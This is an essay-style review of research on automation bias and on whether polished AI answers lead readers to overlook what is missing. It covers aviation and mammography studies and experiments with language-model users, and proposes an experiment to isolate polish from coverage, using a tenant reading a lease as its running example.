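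Ease of reading might even make an answer seem less complete. In the experiment by Jonas and colleagues, a scientific style made readers trust summaries more, and ease of reading had no effect. If readers judge thoroughness the same way, a dense guide full of legal terms could seem more complete than a smooth one that makes the same six points.

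## What people do when an automated aid stays silent

A reader can stop checking an answer without deciding that it is complete. People who work with an automated aid often let its output replace their own checking, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals, where the aid sounds an alarm or marks a spot on a scan, so the effect there doesn't depend on the quality of any prose.

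Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error. In what researchers call an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display shows a fire. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came, as when a pilot overlooks a gauge in the red because the warning system didn't detect the problem. Both terms refer to errors by the person, not faults in a text. A tenant reading a model's answer makes the first kind of error by believing a false rule about subletting, and something like the second by skipping over the roommate clause because the answer never mentioned it.

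### A simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after 10 seconds.

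Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it, who had the same gauges, missed 0.18 (3%).

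At another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these (65%). They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than the unaided students did, 88.67 against 83.68. Compared with the unaided students, they gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid worked, about two fewer where it gave no prompt, and about four fewer where it gave a wrong one. According to the article's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided students, which is true of the twelve events where the aid failed but not of all 100.

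The students underestimated the aid's coverage but still missed two fifths of the events it left out. Afterwards they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Their estimates may have been higher during the flights, before they had seen it fail. Even so, asking people what they believe may not be enough to detect this kind of reliance, because a busy person can know that an aid has gaps and not look for them.

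In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed fewer wrong instructions than students with the usual training (2.59 of six, against 3.84). But the training made no significant difference to how many unannounced events they missed, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" next to each instruction. "Verify" could hardly have helped with those events, since it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

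### Mammograms without marks

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found something similar among professionals. They studied software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms so that readers would look at them more closely. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many of the software's failures. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked 10 correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and marked nothing on 9. Twenty readers saw the films with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

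The table gives the share of correct decisions about whether to call the woman back for more tests.

| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

The biggest difference was for cancers with no marks at all. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them hardly changed the gap (33% against 54%).

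The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they added the unaided group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results. The unaided readers also did somewhat better on correctly marked cancers and somewhat worse on healthy films, so they may just have been more willing to call women back. That could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it.

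Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead. Readers may have searched the film less carefully, or noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless.

They also point out that relying on the absence of marks could be rational. All the readers with the software had used it in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers tried to keep readers from noticing the change.

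The software marked a much smaller share of the cancers than in the earlier trial, yet five of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought its marks were more useful because fewer of them were distracting. These readers apparently mistook a cleaner display for a better one, much as people may mistake a polished model answer for a complete one, although five readers are very few.

### Missed and wrong prompts from newer AI

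Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided mismatched groups by having the same ten readers go through 60 mammogram cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy cases the AI wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

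The researchers conclude that developers should worry most about missed cancers, because readers "may dismiss false-positive suggestions" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). But both changes would also have occurred if readers had called fewer women back in the second round. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had 14 cases of each kind and its readers had little experience of using AI.

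The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers attributing the readers' misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the fixation rate fell by 6% while detection fell by nearly half, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless.

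Another 2026 experiment makes that more plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed wrong AI output in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading the image themselves. When they saw it only after their own reading, they still changed a correct judgment to match it in 33.9% of cases. They had already searched the image by then, so a less thorough search can't explain the change.

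An aid can also raise overall performance while limiting what people find. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 study of images from swallowed cameras, reports that readers found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with AI and 86.4% without it. With AI, they recorded no lesions that it hadn't flagged. Few lesions were left to find, so this doesn't prove that the readers had stopped looking for others. If they had, a less thorough AI would be much more dangerous.

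Other studies are more reassuring. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) counted 86 occasions when at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76, and on 52 of those 76 the AI had missed a fracture. The count excludes occasions when most of the radiologists agreed with the AI and a fracture was missed, so it shows that specialists can catch an AI's omissions but not how often they fail to. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high for AI opinions as for human ones.

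It is also unclear whether a missing prompt misleads people more than a wrong one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of 2026 experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, found no evidence that the type of error affected how willing people were to follow the AI. The students in Skitka's study made more errors with wrong prompts than with missing ones, while the mammogram readers studied by Taib and colleagues had more trouble when the AI missed something.

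### What makes automation bias stronger or weaker

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor an aid too little when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the flight simulator. A tenant reading at home in the evening has fewer distractions, but one who consults a chatbot in the landlord's office may be nearly as busy as the students were.

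Expertise gives only partial protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found this lack of monitoring in both novices and experts, and simple practice didn't correct it. Later studies suggest that experience helps people resist wrong prompts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. But in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions also misled very experienced radiologists. When the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, their accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Experience may help even less when there is no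 prompt to question, since the readers in the eye-tracking study had plenty of experience.

Accountability can reduce errors or increase them. In a later simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with fake AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's results would be kept on file than when they believed the results would be deleted, presumably because they did not want a lasting record of having overruled an AI that turned out to be right.

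People tend to catch more of an automated aid's failures when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, because a steady aid gives them little reason to keep checking. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Chatbot users face the same difficulty whenever a company replaces the model behind a familiar product.

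### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists make a related error even without an automated aid. A radiologist who finds one fracture on an X-ray is less likely to report a second than if the second had been the only one there. The radiologist William Tuddenham called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that radiologists feel satisfied with the first find and stop looking too soon.

The term "satisfaction of search" has outlasted the theory that people stop searching early because they have found something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, reports that Kevin Berbaum and colleagues showed this theory to be wrong. Other explanations include that the first find sets people looking for more of the same kind of thing, and that keeping it in mind uses up attention. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and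 colleagues, 2021) uses the newer name in its title because that name doesn't assume a cause.

Early stopping has since regained some support. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of natural scenes. Some scenes had one face, and others had an obvious face and a faint one. The researchers report evidence that people end their search prematurely, but acknowledge that earlier tests gave mixed results.

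Whether the effect applies to written answers depends on its cause. If people stop looking once they have found something worthwhile, a tenant who gets six good points may never open a second source. If the first find interferes with how people scan an image, we can infer very little about tenants from the effect. The two cases also differ because the second fracture is on the film, while the point about roommates is missing from the answer.

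### From alarms to answers

The lease may be the best parallel to the mammogram. Suppose the tenant reads it alongside the model's answer, looks up each of the six points, and skims past the words "joint and several" because the answer didn't mention them. As with the gauges and the films, the evidence was there to see, but the tenant missed it without a prompt. The parallel is weaker for the landlord's spoken promises, because if they aren't in the lease, the tenant has to think of them unaided.

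Another difference is that an alarm is meant to go off whenever something is wrong, so silence from a working alarm means that everything is probably fine. A list of six things to check doesn't imply that there is no seventh. That changes if the list is presented as complete, for instance under the heading "Everything to check before you sign", or if the tenant asks whether there is anything else and the model says no. A reader who then stops looking is in much the same position as somebody relying on an alarm.

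Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the lack of an alert as reassurance, regardless of how often the system misses things. They offer it as a hypothesis and have no data of their own. They argue that asking clinicians to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's output can't help, because without an alert there is no moment to ask for one. This seems too pessimistic, since a hospital could require a judgment on every case before revealing whether the AI had flagged it, which would cover cases without an alert.

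Trusting silence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The software marks the films of 9 of those 10 and leaves the films of 27% of the healthy women unmarked, which is close to the rates that Alberdi and colleagues give. About 268 women then have unmarked films, and one of them has cancer. Their chance of cancer is about 1 in 268, down from 1 in 100, so a reader with limited time has a sound reason to spend less of it on those films.

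A tenant could reason the same way only if they knew how often the model includes the points that matter. Everyday use mostly teaches people whether the points it does include are right. Someone who checked GPT-5's lists of names in the tests by Ji and colleagues would have found good reason to trust the names it gave, but learned nothing about the ones it left out.

None of these experiments compared a well-worded aid with a clumsily worded one, so they can't show whether better wording increases reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

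## What studies of language-model users have found

Studies of language-model users are closer to the tenant's situation than studies of alarms and mammograms, because the users read written answers. Several experiments varied how an answer was written or presented. But most asked readers whether an answer was correct or trustworthy, and none asked what share of the relevant points they thought it contained. Each study therefore tests only part of the sequence in which an answer omits something, polished writing strengthens the reader's mistaken belief that the answer is complete, and the reader acts on that belief.

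### Longer explanations, surer readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, such as what two carts share just after they collide and stick together (their velocity). Participants read the model's answer and explanation but did not see its confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

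The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

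This is indirect evidence about polish. Something about the presentation raised participants' confidence without making it more accurate, but length differs from polish because a longer explanation also contains more reasons. Participants were also judging whether a single answer was right, not whether a list was complete. The models are old, but how people respond to explanations has probably changed less than the models have.

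Steyvers and colleagues also examined a remedy. They had the models write explanations that began with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. To simulate a system whose wording always matched the model's own confidence, the researchers then kept only the trials in which the two matched. In these trials, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to improve on the model. When they rejected its choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

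Matching a model's wording to its confidence would help less with omissions. A model could be rightly very confident in all six lease points it gave and tell the tenant "I am sure", even though the answer lacked four others. To warn about omissions, the system would need to estimate how much its answer covered, and its confidence in the points it wrote doesn't provide that estimate.

### Explanations and follow-up questions

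Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prepared response from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

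| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Would ask a follow-up after a right answer | Would ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

(The wrong answers often got more agreement than the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.)

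Explanations increased participants' agreement with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources were more useful, because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

The follow-up questions matter most for coverage, because asking "Is there anything else?" is the easiest way for a tenant to learn about the other four points. An explanation cut the share of people who would ask a follow-up by 43 percentage points when Theta was right and by 38 when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers therefore satisfied readers almost as often as explanations of right ones.

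The experiment doesn't show that the explanations created a false sense of completeness. A bare "yes" does contain less than a "yes" with reasons, and one participant wrote that "One sentence answers felt incomplete". These readers noticed that something was missing, and the explanation supplied it. The experiment didn't include explanations with important points removed, so it can't show whether those would have satisfied readers equally well.

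People did agree less often with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). For example, Theta's explanation for the Brazil question put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, yet concluded that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people. The result rests on only three flawed explanations, which arose by accident, and unlike an omission, a contradiction is visible in the text.

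### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, directly compared omissions with other flaws. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound; in the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

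Participants flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of sound reasoning, so removing a step raised the flagging rate by only about 24 percentage points.

Readers who missed a flaw agreed with the model and trusted it about as much as readers of sound reasoning did. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the reader missed it and reported high agreement with the model or high trust in it. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details.

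This is the best evidence here that users of language models overlook what is missing, but it has two weaknesses. The question was about errors, and a reader might notice a skipped step without considering it an error. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. Still, a gap in an argument should be easier to notice than a gap in a list, because the steps before and after it have to connect. A tenant reading a list that covers subletting and insurance has no such reason to expect a point about roommates.

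The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in another. Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning had no error, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms.

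Confident wording made people less likely to flag errors but didn't raise their trust in the model, which averaged 2.70 out of 7 with both neutral and confident wording. A researcher who measured only trust would have found no effect. Similarly, the students in the flight simulator knew their aid had gaps but didn't look for them. Confidence and polish are different qualities, though, and a text can have either without the other.

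Park and colleagues also examined reasoning that six models had written themselves. The most common flaw was omission, which was also the flaw readers found hardest to detect.

### The nearest measures of perceived coverage

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring perceived coverage. They had 278 people consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and garbage bags. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers made some summaries positive and others negative by changing the opinions but keeping the structure.

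When the summary and the reviews agreed, 89.3% of responses indicated that the person had all the information they needed, compared with 80.6% when the two conflicted. A conflicting second source may prompt some people to ask what else they don't know. But as with the school articles, people can feel they have enough for a decision without believing they have nearly everything. The experiment doesn't test the effect of polish, because the positive and negative summaries were written in the same way.

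*Lost Before Translation* (2026) measured how balanced a text seemed, another judgement related to perceived coverage. In one of its studies, people read a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The text raised free speech, educational value, safety and the university's reputation. Some people read the original, and others read a version that AI systems had retold to one another about a hundred times. The retold version made the same kinds of argument, but agreement that it presented both sides fairly was 4.46 out of 7, compared with 6.46 for the original.

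This result is the opposite of what one might have expected if prose from a model automatically made a text seem more complete. But balance depends on emphasis as well as on which points are included, and readers of the retold version gave more weight to safety. The retelling may also have changed the text in ways unrelated to how smoothly it read.

In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), participants compared answers from recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with accepted human answers to 363 questions about the languages engineers use to design computer chips. They preferred the model's answer for readability 58.3% of the time and the human's 35.1%. Yet they judged that the model's answer fully covered the core of the human one in only 50.7% of cases. They judged that it partly covered the core in another 41.3% and missed it in 7.7%.

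Readable answers with gaps are therefore still common, at least in this technical field. The figures don't show whether the most readable answers were also the least complete. They also don't show what an ordinary user would have believed, because these participants could compare the model's answer with the human one, which an engineer who has only the model's answer can't do.

### Clarifying questions

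An answer can also seem to meet a reader's needs for reasons unrelated to its prose. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each scenario had three requirements, for example installation within a week. Every participant received three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

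All the answers came from the same pool of prepared paragraphs, so the quality of the writing can't explain a difference between the groups. People who had answered the questions felt more strongly than the others that the assistant understood and reflected what they wanted. They spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each answer, while the others spent 80.7 seconds. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

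They also accepted more of the correct answers (76%, compared with 61%). Some of this increase was reasonable, because the assistant had fitted its answers to the preferences they had just expressed. But the questions didn't help people tell faulty answers from correct ones.

The extra acceptance was greatest when the broken requirement belonged to a topic the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of faulty answers in that case, and 43% when the requirement belonged to the other topic. A chatbot that asks "Will you have roommates?" might similarly lead the tenant to think its answer covers roommates, even if it never mentions unpaid rent. This is an extrapolation, since Zheng and colleagues planted broken requirements rather than omissions, and participants could see the requirements on the screen.

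This result makes comparisons of whole products harder to interpret. If one chatbot writes better than another and also asks more questions, its users may check its answers less because they feel understood, and the quality of its prose may have little effect.

### Do users stop looking?

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a topic, such as how to grow vegetables, from either a language model or a web search, then wrote advice for a friend. They could usually search or ask questions for as long as they wanted. Those who used a language model wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice. Other people, who didn't know which tool each writer had used, found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

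Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes an experiment with 1,979 people that tested whether advice based on a model's answer is sparser because the model provides fewer facts. Everyone received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary in the style of ChatGPT. People who read the summary still passed on less of the information in their advice, so omissions in the model's answer can't account for the difference.

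People who used a language model felt that they had learned less than people who used web search did. This is evidence against a simple illusion of completeness, because if a smooth summary had convinced them that they knew the whole subject, they should have felt that they had learned at least as much. However, people can feel that they learned little and still assume that there isn't much more to know, as a tenant might after reading six short points about leases.

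The worry that people mistake fluency for completeness fits participants' behaviour better than their impressions. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes another experiment, in which a model provided web links alongside its summaries. Once people had a summary, they "weren't motivated to dig deeper into the original sources", and their knowledge remained shallower. They may have thought the summary was complete, or just wanted to finish. Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might have read further.

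People who search less haven't always given up too soon. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people use either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Those with the model finished faster, entered fewer queries and were more satisfied. But one question to a model can ask for both measurements of both cars, which might otherwise take four searches.

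When the model was right, its users chose about as accurately as the others. The last comparison included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats down. Many users relied on the wrong figure. They stopped before checking something that mattered because the model's answer contained a wrong number, not because it left one out.

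Using data from everyday browsing, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people visited a broader range of websites after they began using language models, and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. This counts against a broad claim that chatbots end people's searches, although people may also start using language models when they have more to look up. The finding is weak evidence of whether people check any particular answer, since a tenant could visit more sites each month and still sign the lease without checking the chatbot's list.

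### When Claude's work looks finished

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked in real conversations for signs that users checked the answers of its model, Claude. "Fluency" in the title means skill at using AI, not how smoothly a text reads. A model classified 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

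When Claude produced an artifact, users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7 points), or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points). Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, which is close to the claim that polish misleads people about how complete an answer is.

Anthropic does not define "missing context". The term could mean something Claude had left out of its answer, or background information that Claude lacked about the user's task. If it means the second, the drop might have a harmless explanation. Users who wanted an artifact were more likely to state their goal clearly, by 14.7 percentage points, and to give examples, by 13.4 points. They may have identified less missing context because they had supplied more of it at the start.

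Users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were four times as likely to identify missing context as those who didn't. Refinement was also more common in conversations with artifacts, so users should have identified missing context more often there, which makes the drop harder to dismiss.

Anthropic offers two other explanations. Factual precision may matter less in designing a screen than in writing a legal analysis. Users may also test code or show a draft to a colleague, which wouldn't appear in the conversation. The data are correlational, and artifacts differ from ordinary answers in purpose as well as polish, so the study can't separate these causes. It also covered only conversations with several exchanges, so a tenant who reads one polished answer, feels satisfied and leaves would not be in the sample.

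### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people admit that they don't know enough. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six difficult questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a model, chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

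In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. Across the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the model answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it.

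Participants followed the model a little less and got slightly more answers right when they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. But those with access to the model still declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it. People were just as reluctant to say "I don't know" in the last experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

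The experiments show that a ready answer can make people stop admitting ignorance, but they do not show that fluency is the reason, because the researchers never compared fluent advice with clumsy advice. They list fluency as one possible cause, along with trust in AI and the ease of committing to an answer someone else has supplied. The advice was also deliberately wrong, so accuracy fell more than it would with a more reliable model.

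Each film question had a single fact as its answer, so the study did not directly test coverage. It is still relevant to the tenant's next step. Someone who would have admitted to knowing nothing about leases and taken the contract to a legal clinic may feel ready to sign it after reading six good points.

### The evidence for each link

None of these studies compared a smooth answer with a clumsy one that made the same points, so the entries under "Polish" in the table concern length, tone or another feature of presentation. "Against" marks evidence against a link, and a dash means the study provides no useful evidence about it.

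| Study | Omission | Belief | Polish | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | – | – | Longer explanations raised confidence that an answer was right | – |
| Kim and colleagues | – | – | Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers | With an explanation, fewer people would ask a follow-up question |
| Park and colleagues | Omissions were the most common flaw in models' reasoning | Readers flagged only 39.4% of omissions | Confident wording made readers flag fewer errors | – |
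| Wang and colleagues | – | 80.6% to 89.3% of responses indicated that the person had all the information needed | – | – |
| *Lost Before Translation* | – | – | Against: text retold by AI seemed less balanced | – |
| *When LLMs Over-Answer* | 49.0% of model answers did not fully cover the core of the human answer | – | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | Clarifying questions made people feel better understood | – | People reviewed answers for less time and accepted more faulty ones |
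| Melumad and Yun | – | Against: users of language models felt they had learned less | – | After a summary, people had little motivation to read the sources |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | – | – | – | Users relied on a wrong figure |
| Gholami and colleagues | – | – | – | Against: people who adopted language models visited more websites |
| Anthropic | – | Users identified missing context less often when Claude made an artifact | A finished look is one of several possible causes | Users checked facts less often |
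| Marcoccia and colleagues | – | – | – | With AI advice available, people rarely declined to answer |

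## Designing a test that isolates polish

To test whether polish misleads readers about coverage, researchers would have to vary the two separately. The simplest way is to write four versions of one answer and show each reader one.

| | Polished prose | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | All ten lease points, smoothly written | The same ten points, clumsily written |
| Half coverage | Five of the points, smoothly written | The same five points, clumsily written |

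A two-by-two factorial design can isolate polish by varying it independently of coverage. Each answer is either polished or plain, and either complete or incomplete. "Plain" here means rough and awkward, not simplified like a plain-language summary. The school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues varied only coverage.

If every half answer left out the same five obscure points, readers might overlook the gap however the answers were worded. A safer test splits the list into two halves and gives some readers an answer covering one half and others an answer covering the other. With the housing adviser's weights, each half can have two heavy points and three light ones, so its coverage is 0.5 with or without the weights.

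### What has to stay the same

An answer with half the points is naturally shorter, and readers may notice the difference in length. In *Lost Before Translation*, a model passed on a 195-word news story a hundred times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Readers rated relayed texts as more polished and credible, but coverage, length and wording had all changed, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of polish. Another part of the study used better-controlled texts, ten passages on artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts in 55 to 60 words but in language that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact".

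The half answers about leases can match the full ones in length by explaining each point more fully without touching on the missing points. The extra detail might make a half answer look thorough, but the polished and plain versions would have the same extra detail, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

Formatting matters too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, longer answers and those with more lists and headings tended to score higher. The number of headings could also affect how much an answer seems to cover. In the fault-tree experiment, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported in *Fault Trees*, splitting a branch in two made that cause seem more important. All four lease answers could therefore use the same three broad headings,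 such as "Costs", "Living there" and "Leaving".

The versions should also cite the same sources. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. A question about leases is in that category. The versions also need the same hedges, since confident wording alone can make readers flag fewer errors.

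These controls limit what an experiment can show. Good organisation is part of polish, so an experiment that gives every version the same headings tests only the effect of polished sentences. If it found no effect, researchers would need another experiment to find out whether neat headings mislead people.

### Writing the same facts badly

A model can write the plain version, but it may change more than the prose. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ran into this problem while studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether film reviews began with a vowel. One review was full of typos, which GPT-4o also corrected. The review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and the rise could easily be mistaken for an effect of the first letter.

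The solution is to rewrite the review twice and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o turned the first rewrite back into a review that began with a vowel. Both rewrites had correct spelling, and both scored −5.6.

For the lease, a model could rewrite the original answer in plain prose and then rewrite the result in polished prose. Readers would see only the two rewrites. Comparing them cancels a side effect of rewriting only if that effect is about equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful here. A model may add a few words or drop a hedge when it polishes text, and cut words or add a hedge when it makes text plainer. Researchers therefore have to check the length, hedges and facts themselves.

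It is easy to change a fact by accident. Take this polished sentence:

> If your lease is "joint and several" and a roommate stops paying, the landlord can sue you for the missing rent.

A careless plain version might read:

> The lease may be "joint and several". A roommate may stop paying. The landlord can sue you for the rent.

The "if" has gone, so the landlord now seems able to sue under any lease. This version keeps the condition:

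> Some leases are "joint and several". With these, the landlord can sue you. This is for rent. It is rent a roommate stopped paying.

It is awkward but accurate, and only 16% longer than the polished sentence. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allowed a difference of up to 20% when matching texts for length.

Two people who don't know the purpose of the experiment can mark each version against the reference list to catch changes like the lost "if". They should mark the parts of each point separately, including any condition or exception, and note any statement that appears in only one version. A single completeness score, like the one Nakarmi and colleagues compared across writing styles, could stay the same even if a version dropped a condition.

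A separate group of readers should also answer a few factual questions about each version. If they can't tell from the plain version who may sue whom, that version has conveyed less information, and a lower estimate of its coverage would be partly correct.

### Ways to measure fluency

The researchers also have to show that the polished version is more fluent. Readability formulas are a poor way to do this. Flesch reading ease, one of the best known, gives higher scores to text with shorter sentences and fewer syllables per word. The polished sentence about joint and several leases scores about 77, while the accurate plain version scores about 95, so the formula rates the plain version as easier to read even though it is clumsier.

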